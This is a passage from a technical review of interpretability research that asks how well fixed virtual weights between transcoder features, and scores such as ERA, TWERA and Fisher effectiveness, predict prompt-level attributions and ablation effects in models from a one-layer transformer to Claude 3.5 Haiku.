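The same can happen with TWERA. A virtual weight of 0.01 and a target-weighted average activation of 40 give a TWERA of 0.4, while a weight of 0.5 and an average of 0.6 give only 0.3. The weaker connection ranks higher because its source fires strongly when the target does. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with strong TWERA values, and concluded that TWERA substantially changes which connections look important, in addition to removing large interference weights. The weight still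 has some effect, since a weight of zero would make TWERA zero. In general, the factor that varies proportionally more across pairs tends to dominate the ranking.

Two controls can show how much the weight contributes. The first scores each pair by its co-activation factor alone, as in the last row of the table. The second shuffles the virtual weights among pairs, recomputes the score and measures agreement again. If agreement barely falls, the score may still be useful for finding likely edges, but it provides little evidence that the fixed weights predict anything. The frequency score in the toy-model note similarly tests how much can be predicted just from how often a connection is in use.

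### Held-out prompts

The text used to estimate activation statistics for ERA and TWERA must not include the prompts used to test them. Otherwise, the scores are computed partly from the same activations as the attributions they are meant to predict. In the extreme case, where the target is active on only one token in the sample and that token is also the test case, ERA equals the residual-direct contribution times a constant, so the rank agreement is perfect for any model.

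A large sample doesn't fully remove the problem, because only tokens on which the target fires count, and some features fire very rarely. Suppose the averages in the worked example came from just two tokens, one of them from the test prompt. Leaving out the test prompt changes the average activations from 0.01, 1, 3, 2 and 5 to 0.02, 1, 2, 2 and 0. ERA's correlation over all five sources then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, because source 5's high average came entirely from the test prompt.

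Holding out whole documents is safer than holding out individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens often activate the same features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* followed this principle in its pruning tests, estimating scores on about 537 million tokens and measuring the pruned model's loss on separate text. Raw virtual weights don't need this kind of split.

Researchers must also compute attributions separately for each test prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that ERA resembles an average of attribution graphs within a token position. Comparing ERA with an average graph would therefore largely compare a quantity with itself. Dunefsky and colleagues raise the related objection that averaging over inputs discards information about how much a connection matters on any single input.

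A score estimated on web pages may agree well with attributions on held-out web pages but poorly with attributions on code, because different features fire together in code. *Circuit Insights* makes this criticism of TWERA, arguing that it is sensitive to the dataset because it diverges from the raw weights. Testing the score on a second kind of text would measure how much of the agreement carries over.

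### Testing the prompt attributions

Rank agreement treats the order of prompt attributions as correct, so it matters how well those attributions match the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating (switching off) every feature in each graph and recording the change in features downstream. They compared these changes with graph influence, which adds up the strength of all paths from one feature to another, including paths through other features. They divided each change by the downstream feature's original activation, then took the absolute value because influence has no sign. The Spearman correlation between influence and these normalized changes averaged 0.72 across the prompts.

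This result supports the prompt graphs, but it doesn't validate global weights, because the comparison didn't use virtual weights, ERA or TWERA as predictors. Graph influence and ablation effects come from the same prompt, and both depend on how active the source was there. The correlation could be just as high in a model whose virtual weights ranked the edges badly.

Part of the agreement also comes from the design of the test. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns during their interventions, and they point out that this makes a direct effect between two features nearly certain to match the graph. The test is more informative about whether effects continue as predicted through intermediate features. But the intervention also fixed the MLP outputs in the source feature's layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary, and this suppresses some of those further effects.

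A second test on 20 prompts measured how much each ablation changed the model's output distribution. Graph influence correlated most closely with that change, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. A score that orders direct edges correctly may therefore still rank the wrong features as most important to the output.

A global score that correlates with attributions may not correlate with ablation effects, even if the attributions do. If the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with the attributions on some set of pairs, and the attributions had a correlation of 0.72 with ablation effects on the same set, the correlation between the score and the ablation effects could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.00. Even if the score's correlation with the attributions were 0.95, the range would be 0.47 to 0.90. Showing that global scores predict the effects of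 interventions therefore requires comparing the two directly.

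## Comparisons in multi-layer language models

No large published study appears to have measured rank agreement between raw virtual weights and prompt attributions in a multi-layer language model. Several papers check fixed weights with less direct tests, such as whether the connected features make sense together, ever fire on the same token, or appear in the graph for one chosen prompt. Most of these tests involve only a handful of features.

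### The strongest connections of one feature

In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a "Say a game name" feature, which promotes the names of games. They sorted its connections by absolute virtual weight. Many of the top features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, many more of the top features made sense. The most interpretable ones from the first list, another "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, stayed on the second list, while many unrelated ones dropped out.

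Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the virtual weights contain a useful signal that interference had hidden. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because features that fire on the same tokens tend to have related meanings whether or not one drives the other. Sorting by co-activation alone might have produced an equally readable list, and they do not report that control. This is plausible because many tiny weights have high TWERA values. The frisbee feature and the second game feature are better evidence for the raw weights, because they ranked high before the score included any activation data.

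This comparison also judges connections by whether a person can make sense of them, which differs from how much they contribute on a prompt. That judgement can be wrong. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts, but it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Some of the game feature's puzzling connections may likewise be real connections to features that nobody has understood correctly.

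### Where interference comes from

A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a large transcoder has features, so the features' encoder and decoder vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Almost every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight. Training pushes an unwanted weight toward zero only if the weight increases the loss. A positive weight raises the target's pre-activation when the source fires, but this has no further effect if the target stays below its activation threshold. A large virtual weight can therefore be harmless if other inputs keep the target off whenever the source is on.

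Such weights can easily outrank genuine connections. Suppose that the stream has 4,000 dimensions, that every encoder and decoder vector has length 1, and that a target has 10 million possible sources. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the virtual weights would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.016. A genuine connection with a weight of 0.05 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, yet nearly 8,000 of the random weights would be larger. Trained vectors aren't random, so the numbers in a real model will differ, but with so many candidates, even a small rate of accidental large weights can make the real connections hard to find.

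### How many large weights are in use

To see whether the game feature was typical, Ameisen and colleagues used their sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens. The features all came from pruned attribution graphs for addition prompts. They computed the virtual weight of every connection into or out of these features and counted a connection as unused if its two features never fired on the same token.

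Most of the weights were small, and small weights were usually unused. In many size ranges, fewer than 10% of connections were used. More importantly, a significant proportion of positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million, were also unused. If the analysis used the largest transcoder for this model, which has 10 million features, it covered roughly 9 billion connections, and the top millionth would contain about 9,000 of them.

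Many of the connections with the largest raw weights therefore could not appear as residual-direct contributions in any attribution graph drawn from the sampled text. This is the best large-scale evidence that a large virtual weight alone does not reliably indicate a large prompt attribution. The weights may still be informative, because the description of the results suggests that very large positive weights were in use more often than small ones. If so, weight would give some information about which features fire together.

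Ameisen and colleagues say the analysis suggests interference but is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. In the largest transcoder, 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, so a typical feature fires on about nine tokens in a million. If two such features fired independently, they would be expected to coincide only about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens. An unrelated pair would therefore normally share no tokens, and a pair with a real connection that matters only in rare contexts could easily look the same. Features for specific kinds of addition may be especially prone to this problem, since the sums that need them could be uncommon in general text.

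Negative weights are even harder to judge. Large negative weights were much less common among feature pairs that fired together than among all pairs, but we would expect this if they reliably prevent their target features from firing. The case for interference therefore depends on the positive weights.

The definition of use is also lenient in that a connection counts as used if its two features fire together on a single token, even if the source's contribution there was negligible next to the target's other inputs. The share of large weights that regularly make a large contribution could therefore be well below the share counted as used. All 1,000 features came from addition graphs, so the percentages may not hold for the model's other features.

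### Restricting the features to one domain

Instead of adding co-activation statistics, researchers can study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in the 18-layer model and in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 10,000 prompts cover every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid and see which sums it responds to. They report that after they filtered out features that were rarely or never active on these prompts, most of the remaining connections were interpretable.

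The connections also formed an orderly structure. Features that detect one of the numbers feed "lookup table" features, which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed features that represent a property of the sum, such as ending in 5. The middle step is needed because the pre-activation of a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a sum of one term for each number. If such a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5.

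The global map includes connections that no single prompt would use together. For example, a feature for outputs ending in 5 receives input from both the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the one for 7 and 8, but only the first should fire on the prompt 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues describe the map as a more general version of the attribution graph for that prompt. This is the closest they come to comparing virtual weights with prompt attributions, but they do it by inspection and do not report how many of the graph's edges have large virtual weights.

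Interventions on 36 + 59 support part of the shared structure. Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 or 9 also weakened the 6-and-9 lookup features and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features that track the sum's approximate size mostly intact. Inhibiting the lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. At least for this sum, the route from lookup feature to final digit therefore appears in the fixed weights, the prompt's attribution graph and the model's behaviour.

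The random-vector example helps explain why the restriction works so well. Among 10 million sources, nearly 8,000 had accidental weights above 0.05. Among the 2,931 features in the 18-layer model's addition map, only about two would, so a real connection of that size would rank near the top. The restriction cuts the number of feature pairs from tens of trillions to about 4 million. The remaining features are also more likely to fire together, since they all respond to the same kind of prompt.

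The restriction doesn't remove all interference, though. It keeps both the lookup features for final digits 6 and 9 and those for 7 and 8, but no single sum has both pairs, so a large weight between two such features could still be accidental.

Addition is also an unusually favourable domain, because the grid shows precisely what each feature does. Some of the improvement over the game feature may come from better knowledge of the features rather than less interference, and the study cannot separate the two. Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly difficult to understand. They mention one exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the inputs to features for harmful requests included features for many specific categories of harm.

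### Fixed weights beside a prompt graph

*Circuit Insights* compares a feature's strongest weight-based connections with an attribution graph for a single prompt. The feature is in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and fires on variants of the word "all". The graph was made with the *circuit-tracer* library for the prompt "The team completed all". Two connections into the feature are strong in both, one from a feature in layer 18 and one from a feature in layer 16. A connection from a layer-0 feature to the layer-18 feature also appears in both.

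The overlap between the graph and the weight-based list is unlikely to be a coincidence. Each layer's transcoder has about 16,000 features, so the layer-20 feature has roughly 330,000 possible sources. If the graph and the list each contained ten sources, and the list were random, they would share about 0.0003 sources on average.

Still, *Circuit Insights* claims more than this comparison supports. Its main text says that many strong weight-based connections align with attribution graphs, and it cites this one feature on one prompt as the illustration. The prompt was also favourable, since it ends with the word the feature responds to. The paper doesn't count the strong weights that are missing from the graph, or the graph's edges that have weak weights, so readers can't calculate how much the two lists overlap. It does acknowledge that the shared connections may not appear in every context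 that contains "all".

The weights from tokens to the layer-20 feature were much worse predictors. The tokens with the highest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates the feature. In the prompt graph, the embedding of "all" contributed the most (8.91), followed by the layer-18 feature (8.03).

These two results do not strictly contradict each other, because "Penh" cannot contribute to a prompt that doesn't contain it, however high its weight. A fairer test would check whether "all" has a large weight to the feature relative to the other words in the prompt. An edge from an embedding can also include routes through attention heads that attend to the current token, which the fixed token weight leaves out. Still, the example shows that the top of a token list can be a poor guide to what a feature responds to.

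For the layer-18 feature, the weights are consistent with the graph. Its strongest token weights include "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 on the prompt. The next-largest contribution, from the layer-0 feature, is 8.39. *Circuit Insights* interprets this as a simple two-step mechanism in which the word directly activates the layer-18 feature, which then helps activate the layer-20 feature.

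### Strong weights that fail in context

*Circuit Insights* tests on a larger scale whether fixed weights can predict which tokens activate a feature. Its method collects tokens that have unusually large weights to the feature, and tokens that describe the earlier features most strongly connected to it. It then runs each token through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the feature. It found at least one such token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

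These percentages show how often fixed weights lead to a correct prediction about a single token. They don't measure rank agreement, because they concern activations rather than attributions. A feature may fail because its large weights are interference, because it has no unusually large weights, or because its weights describe a real connection that matters only in the right context. The last explanation seems especially relevant in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where the success rate drops. In layer 12 of Gemma, few features pass, and most features respond to very specific contexts.

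Two of the paper's examples show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma fires on insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest weights connects it to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. This looks like interference because the topics don't match, but that judgement isn't based on attributions measured on prompts about insects.

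The other example is a layer-3 feature for Python code that draws plots. A layer-2 feature that fires on words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. The connection seems sensible, but neither word activates the layer-3 feature on its own. The paper presents this as a possible false negative, in which the single-token test rejects a meaningful connection because the surrounding code is missing. It concludes that the weights alone cannot show whether the connection is meaningful without an analysis of particular inputs.

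*Circuit Insights* also gives some idea of how much a feature's contributors change from one text to another. For each feature, it sampled 100 texts on which the feature fired, identified the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most in each text, and grouped the texts by their shared contributors. In Gemma, features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. If a feature's main contributors differ between groups, no fixed ranking of its contributors can match every group.

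It is unclear how much of this variation affects residual-direct contributions. The grouping counts an attention head as a different contributor for each relative position it attends to, so two groups may share all their earlier features and differ only in where the heads attended. Restricting the analysis to residual-direct contributions would be more informative about virtual weights.

### Case studies in GPT2-small

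Dunefsky and colleagues carried out nine "blind" case studies on features in layer 8 of GPT2-small. In each, they tried to work out what text a feature responds to without seeing any of that text. They could look at any fixed weights, and at attributions on prompts whose tokens remained hidden. They judged five of their guesses successful, two mostly successful and two unsuccessful. Because the guesses drew on both kinds of evidence, these results don't show how accurate guesses from the weights alone would have been, but several of the studies allow the two to be compared.

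The first feature, in layer 8, fired on semicolons in academic citations. On one prompt, two layer-0 features for semicolons and a layer-6 feature contributed strongly to it. Dunefsky and colleagues found the same two semicolon features among the layer-6 feature's strongest fixed connections from layer 0. This match is impressive given that layer 0 has roughly 25,000 features, but it is loose because the prompt attributions were for the layer-8 feature and the fixed weights were for the layer-6 feature.

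In another study, Dunefsky and colleagues inferred too much from the fixed weights. The main contributor to the feature had strong connections from layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so they guessed that the feature fires on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". But the texts that activated it most all contained forms of "caught" and none of the other synonyms. A fixed weight shows that a source can raise the input to a target, but not that it raises it enough to activate the target.

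One of the two failures involved a feature that depended heavily on earlier tokens. Its fixed connections, some of them through attention heads, repeatedly led to words such as "estimated" and "total", so Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that it responded to phrases like "with a total estimated". This guess fitted many of the texts with the strongest activations, but the feature behaved quite differently in texts with weaker ones. The researchers eventually classed it as a feature for local context and noted that the large role of attention might have been a warning sign.

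Dunefsky and colleagues also compared fixed and prompt-level connections over 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY stands for two digits. GPT2-small tends to complete these with a later year. For the layer-10 features whose activity varied most across the prompts, the strongest prompt-level connections through one layer-9 attention head came from layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. The strongest fixed connections through that head also led to two-digit numbers. They found this somewhat unexpected, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

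Dunefsky and colleagues find that the two lists agree in the types of feature they contain, but they do not count how many individual features appear in both. These fixed weights also include the head's OV matrix, so they differ from the virtual weights that determine residual-direct contributions. The results come from a few qualitative case studies, and Dunefsky and colleagues say that more systematic analysis would strengthen them.

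### Training features to have few connections

If a few large virtual weights accounted for most of a feature's input, one could delete the other connections and lose little. A preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, tested a version of this idea by learning which connections to remove during training. The replacement model used cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs. Each virtual weight had a switch that kept or removed the connection for all inputs. Training adjusted the switches along with the features, using a penalty that favored turning most switches off.

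Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections per feature rose, so the connections that training removed carried some information. But error remained high throughout, and adding connections eventually stopped helping much. This is partly because each layer in the restricted model receives the earlier layers' reconstructions instead of the original model's activations, so errors build up even when every switch is on. In a version with about 100 connections per feature, the features and their strongest connections were often but not always interpretable.

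Many of the features were also dead: they never fired on any of about a million test tokens. Ordinary transcoders and autoencoders trained in the same way also had many dead features, though fewer, which suggests that the restriction was not the main cause. Because so many features were dead, the experiment gives little indication of how many connections a well-trained transcoder would need.

A later feature might have many connections even without interference. If it responds to animals in general, but the earlier layers have separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, it needs a connection from each of them. All of these connections would be real, but only one or two would be active on most prompts.

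The features were trained together with the connections, so they could adapt to having few inputs. A better result would therefore have shown that some set of features with few fixed connections can describe the model well, but not that the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, trained without a limit on connections, correspond to its largest prompt attributions.

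## A one-layer model in which every connection was scored

A large transcoder has too many connections to measure the effect of each one, so comparisons in multi-layer models rely on samples and examples. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson used a model small enough to score every connection, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Their main score averages a connection's effect over a large body of text, so the study compares fixed weights with average use, not with attributions on individual prompts.

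### The model and its virtual weights

The transformer has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of text, mostly English and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features as a replacement for the MLP. Because the transformer has no normalization, a residual-direct contribution exactly equals the source's activation times the virtual weight.

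They then multiplied out the virtual weights between the model's inputs, features and logits. Each input is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text, because the model adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. The weights fall into six families.

| Source | Target | Route | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Logit | Residual stream | 21 million |
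| Feature | Logit | Residual stream | 17 million |
| Input | Feature | Residual stream | 21 million |
| Input | Logit | One attention head | 84 million |
| Input | Feature | One attention head | 84 million |
| Pair of inputs | Attention score | Query-key (QK) product | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The QK weights determine where each head attends, and the other weights determine what reaches a feature or a logit. The expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly when the transcoder's error, which is not scored, is added back at the logits.

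None of the six families of connections links one feature to another. The model has only one MLP, so all its features read the residual stream at the same point and none can write to another. The closest equivalents to feature-to-feature weights are the weights into features and the weights from features to logits.

### Effect on the output

Suppose a source with activation $s$ has a virtual weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$. It adds $sw$ to that logit. The model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If token $j$ has probability $p_j$, removing the weight multiplies that sum by

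$$r = 1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})$$

The log-probability of token $j$ therefore falls by $sw + \log r$, and that of every other token falls by $\log r$. Averaging these changes, weighted by the original probabilities, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL} = p_j\,sw + \log r \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(sw)^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

The approximation comes from expanding $\log r$ to second order in $sw$. Fisher effectiveness is its average over text,

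$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The name refers to the Fisher information matrix, which gives the same second-order estimate for changes to several logits at once. The expectation does not contain $w$, so one pass through the text is enough to score every weight into a logit.

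The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model gives token $j$ a probability near 0 or 1. In an invented example where the source has activation 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an estimated effect of 0.000045 nats, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an estimated effect of 0.08 nats, nearly 1,800 times as much.

When the source is the current token, its activation is always 1, so its residual-direct contributions to the logits equal the virtual weights. Effectiveness instead measures whether a contribution to a logit affected the prediction.

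The average also hides how a weight's effect is distributed across tokens. A weight that changes the output by 0.1 nats on one token in a million has the same effectiveness as a weight that changes it by 0.0000001 nats on every token. The first could be one of the largest edges in the attribution graph for a prompt that includes one of those rare tokens, while the second would be negligible on every prompt.

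### Effect on the loss

Effectiveness has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a weight improves predictions or makes them worse. Turner and colleagues measure this separately as helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. The loss at each position is minus the log-probability of the token that came next in the text. Removing a weight into logit $j$ therefore raises the loss by $sw + \log r$ if token $j$ came next, and by $\log r$ otherwise.

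Comparing this with the KL divergence gives

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] + \mathbb{E}\big[sw\,(y_j - p_j)\big]$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if token $j$ came next and 0 otherwise. The first term is never negative. For a positive weight, the second term is negative if token $j$ follows the source less often than the model predicts, and the weight is harmful if this outweighs the first term.

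The second term is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the virtual weight, so it would be zero if training could adjust each virtual weight independently until the loss stopped falling. No weight into a logit would then be harmful. But 331 million virtual weights share 2.9 million parameters, so improving one weight changes many others. Some of the harm could also come from stopping training while the loss was still falling.

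Olah and colleagues used the same measure in their toy model. They also describe another definition of interference, as the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have without superposition (the packing of many features into few dimensions). By that definition, even a helpful weight can be partly interference if it is too large. When they trained the toy model twice from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

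It takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. When Turner and colleagues measured the effect of individual weights on batches of 16,384 tokens, a weight typically helped on some batches and hurt on others, even if it was clearly helpful on average. A weight's overall helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that it helps on a particular prompt.

### One token and two features

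The clearest example of interference comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct route from the current token and position adds most to "Mrs", the route through attention adds most to "ely", and the MLP adds most to "ATION". "E" still gets the highest total because all three routes raise it fairly strongly.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

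The virtual weight correctly predicts the attribution on this prompt. The token "utions" receives the largest direct contribution from "IN", but the other routes lower its logit enough that it remains unlikely.

Weight size has little influence on effectiveness in this example because it varies much less than the target's typical probability. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, so their squares differ by a factor of roughly 9. The most effective weight is 10,000 times as effective as the median one. Even if it were also the largest weight, a factor of more than 1,000 would have to come from how probable its target tends to be.

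Large weights are a better guide for a feature that fires on Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Its most negative weights go to tokens such as "European" and "fran". Sorting by effectiveness instead of by weight barely changes the list.

Effectiveness works less well for a feature that fires mainly on word endings in European languages, especially French. The feature's largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and most of these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones among the most effective connections, so no effectiveness threshold separates the two.

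### Weights that keep a feature off

A weight into a feature affects the output only through that feature. If the weight changes the feature's activation by $\Delta f$, it changes each logit by $\Delta f$ times the feature's weight to that logit. Its effectiveness is half the average of $\Delta f^2$ times the variance of the feature's weights to the logits, taken under the model's output probabilities. Choosing $\Delta f$ is the difficult part of this calculation.

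The simplest rule, which ERA uses, sets $\Delta f$ to $sw$ when the target is active and to zero otherwise. This rule handles inhibition poorly. A strong negative weight may have its main effect by keeping the target off, and the rule gives no credit to a weight that always does so. Attribution graphs that include only active features have the same limitation.

Turner and colleagues instead recompute the target as if the weight were absent:

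$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(h - sw)$$

Here $f$ is the target's actual activation and $h$ its pre-activation. The transcoder's activation function, JumpReLU, leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This invented example uses a threshold of 1.

| Other inputs | Source's contribution | Activation with the weight | Activation without it | $\Delta f$ by the simple rule | $\Delta f$ by recomputing |
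|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the source keeps the target off, and only the recomputing rule gives it credit. The two rules agree in the second row because the target is active with or without the weight. In the third row, the simple rule gives an excitatory source too much credit, because removing the source can lower the target's activation by only 2 before it reaches zero.

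The same calculation could improve comparisons between global scores and prompt attributions, because it gives a value to connections that an ordinary attribution graph cannot show. But it takes more computation, because the expectation no longer separates from the weight and each pair has to be calculated individually on every token where the source is active.

Recomputing also misses inhibition when either of two sources is enough to keep the target off. Suppose the two sources each contribute −2.5 and the other inputs add up to 3. Removing one source raises the pre-activation from −2 to 0.5, which is still below the threshold, so each source gets zero credit. Removing both would give the target an activation of 3.

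Inhibition matters in this model. For instance, the most effective direct inputs to a feature that fires on newlines include other whitespace tokens, which have negative weights.

### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues tested how effectiveness relates to helpfulness by sampling 1,111 weights from all six families and measuring their helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weight size showed a similar gap in only some families.

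They also removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for giving every token the same probability. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Predictions become much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

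Pruning by effectiveness did far better than pruning by raw weight size at every level tested. This is good evidence that weight size alone is a poor guide to average importance. But effectiveness also includes how often the source is active and how probable the target is, so pruning by those statistics alone would be a useful control.

The advantage over raw size held except for negative weights from features to logits, probably because inhibition causes a similar problem here. A strong negative weight makes its target token improbable, so $p_j(1-p_j)$ is tiny while the weight is in place. If a weight contributes −5 to a token whose probability is 0.0001, the second-order estimate is about 0.001 nats, but removing the weight would change the output by about 0.014 nats.

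Even after pruning, the model has many more virtual weights than anyone could read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent had a confidence interval entirely above zero. Removing every harmful or useless weight would therefore still leave tens of millions.

Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% is about 8 million weights, almost three times the original parameter count. This estimate is rough because it depends on fewer than 200 of the sampled weights.

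It also assumes that the effects of individual weights add up, which they probably don't. The positive values in the sample sum to 0.000144 nats. Scaling that up to 331 million weights gives about 6 nats, more than the 4.94 nats that separate the full model from uniform guessing. The sample is small for this calculation, but one would expect such an excess if many weights had overlapping effects.

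### Whether a better score would help

Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as easier-to-compute substitutes for effectiveness because they assume that a large effect inside the model usually reaches its output. An appendix compares effectiveness with a modified expected attribution on roughly 27,000 weights. The modified version recomputes targets to account for inhibition and uses gradients for attention scores and output probabilities. Turner and colleagues describe the two measures as quite similar but give no correlation in the text.

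The similarity doesn't validate the original ERA, because the modified score already includes some of the same improvements. Part of the similarity also follows from how the scores are defined. For a weight from a token to a logit, the gradient-based attribution to the output probability is $sw\,p_j(1-p_j)$. Since $s$ is 0 or 1, effectiveness equals half the weight times the average of that attribution. The two scores can then rank weights differently only because effectiveness includes the size of the weight as a factor twice.

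Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much. Pruning by effectiveness already reaches a density close to their estimate of the share of helpful weights, so they expect more progress from a better set of features. Some features in the trained transcoder still respond to unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably each have several functions. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might describe the same computation with fewer connections.

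Later work gives some reason to expect more from better scores. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2025 toy model, which connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs through a 16-dimensional bottleneck. They froze the matrix that compresses the inputs, which was not frozen in the original, because freezing it reproduced the earlier results most consistently. They compared raw weight, ERA, TWERA and co-activation frequency with Expected Gradients, which averages gradients taken at different degrees of ablation, and with their own method, which learns a ranking that keeps the loss low no matter how many of the top weights remain.

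Both other methods identified useful weights much better than the four earlier scores did. Pruning with one version of the learned ranking even gave a lower loss than the full model's, presumably because it removed harmful weights. Arora and colleagues argue that removing weights one at a time, which is how helpfulness is measured, ignores how they interact. The backup inhibitors are a simple example of this problem.

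This weakens the argument that better scoring can add little, but it doesn't refute the result for the one-layer transformer. The toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights and a known correct circuit, and Arora and colleagues did not include Fisher effectiveness in the comparison. A learned ranking is also fitted to the loss, so it could identify an excellent set of weights to keep without predicting the edges on any one prompt.

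### What carries over to deeper models

Feature-to-feature weights in a deeper model may behave differently from the weights in this study. A feature's activation varies between occurrences, unlike a token's, so raw weights should rank the inputs to a target less accurately. Later layers can also amplify or cancel a contribution before it reaches the output. In the one-layer model, a contribution to a feature has only one further step to the logits, and each feature's effect on them is fixed.

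Interference is unlikely to be unique to the small model. It appears even in the direct weights between tokens and logits, which do not depend on whether a transcoder found the right features. The co-activation counts from the 18-layer model also suggest interference. But the pruning percentages come from one small network with no normalization, and there is no basis for assuming they hold for other models.

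Turner and colleagues say that neither effectiveness nor helpfulness scales well to frontier models for weights that don't lead directly to logits. They see a continuing need for scores that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

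## Contributions that pass through attention

ERA and TWERA describe only contributions within one token position. A transcoder feature reads and writes at a single position, so anything it contributes to a feature at a later token must pass through at least one attention head. The virtual weight isn't a factor in that contribution. If a feature for the name Sally fires on one token and a feature that promotes the word "Sally" fires ten tokens later, the first feature's residual-direct contribution to the second is zero, however large the virtual weight between them.

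This limits even the most successful use of fixed weights, the addition map by Ameisen and colleagues. The map covers only interactions along residual-direct paths, so it can show how features at the equals sign combine into a sum, but not how information about the two numbers got there.

### The weight through one head

Suppose a single head $h$ carries the contribution from source to target. The contribution is

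$$a_s\,\alpha_h\,\big(e_t^{\top} O_h\, d_s\big)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's position, and $O_h$ is the head's OV matrix. As before, any frozen normalization denominators divide the result. For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all layers below the head's layer, because the head cannot read what the source writes later.

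The factor in brackets, called the per-head weight here, is the same on every prompt, while the activation and the attention weight vary. In the earlier invented example, source D had an activation of 5, an attention weight of 0.4 and a per-head weight of 0.75, so its contribution was 1.5. If the activation were still 5 on another prompt but the head's attention weight on D's token were 0.02, the contribution would be 0.075.

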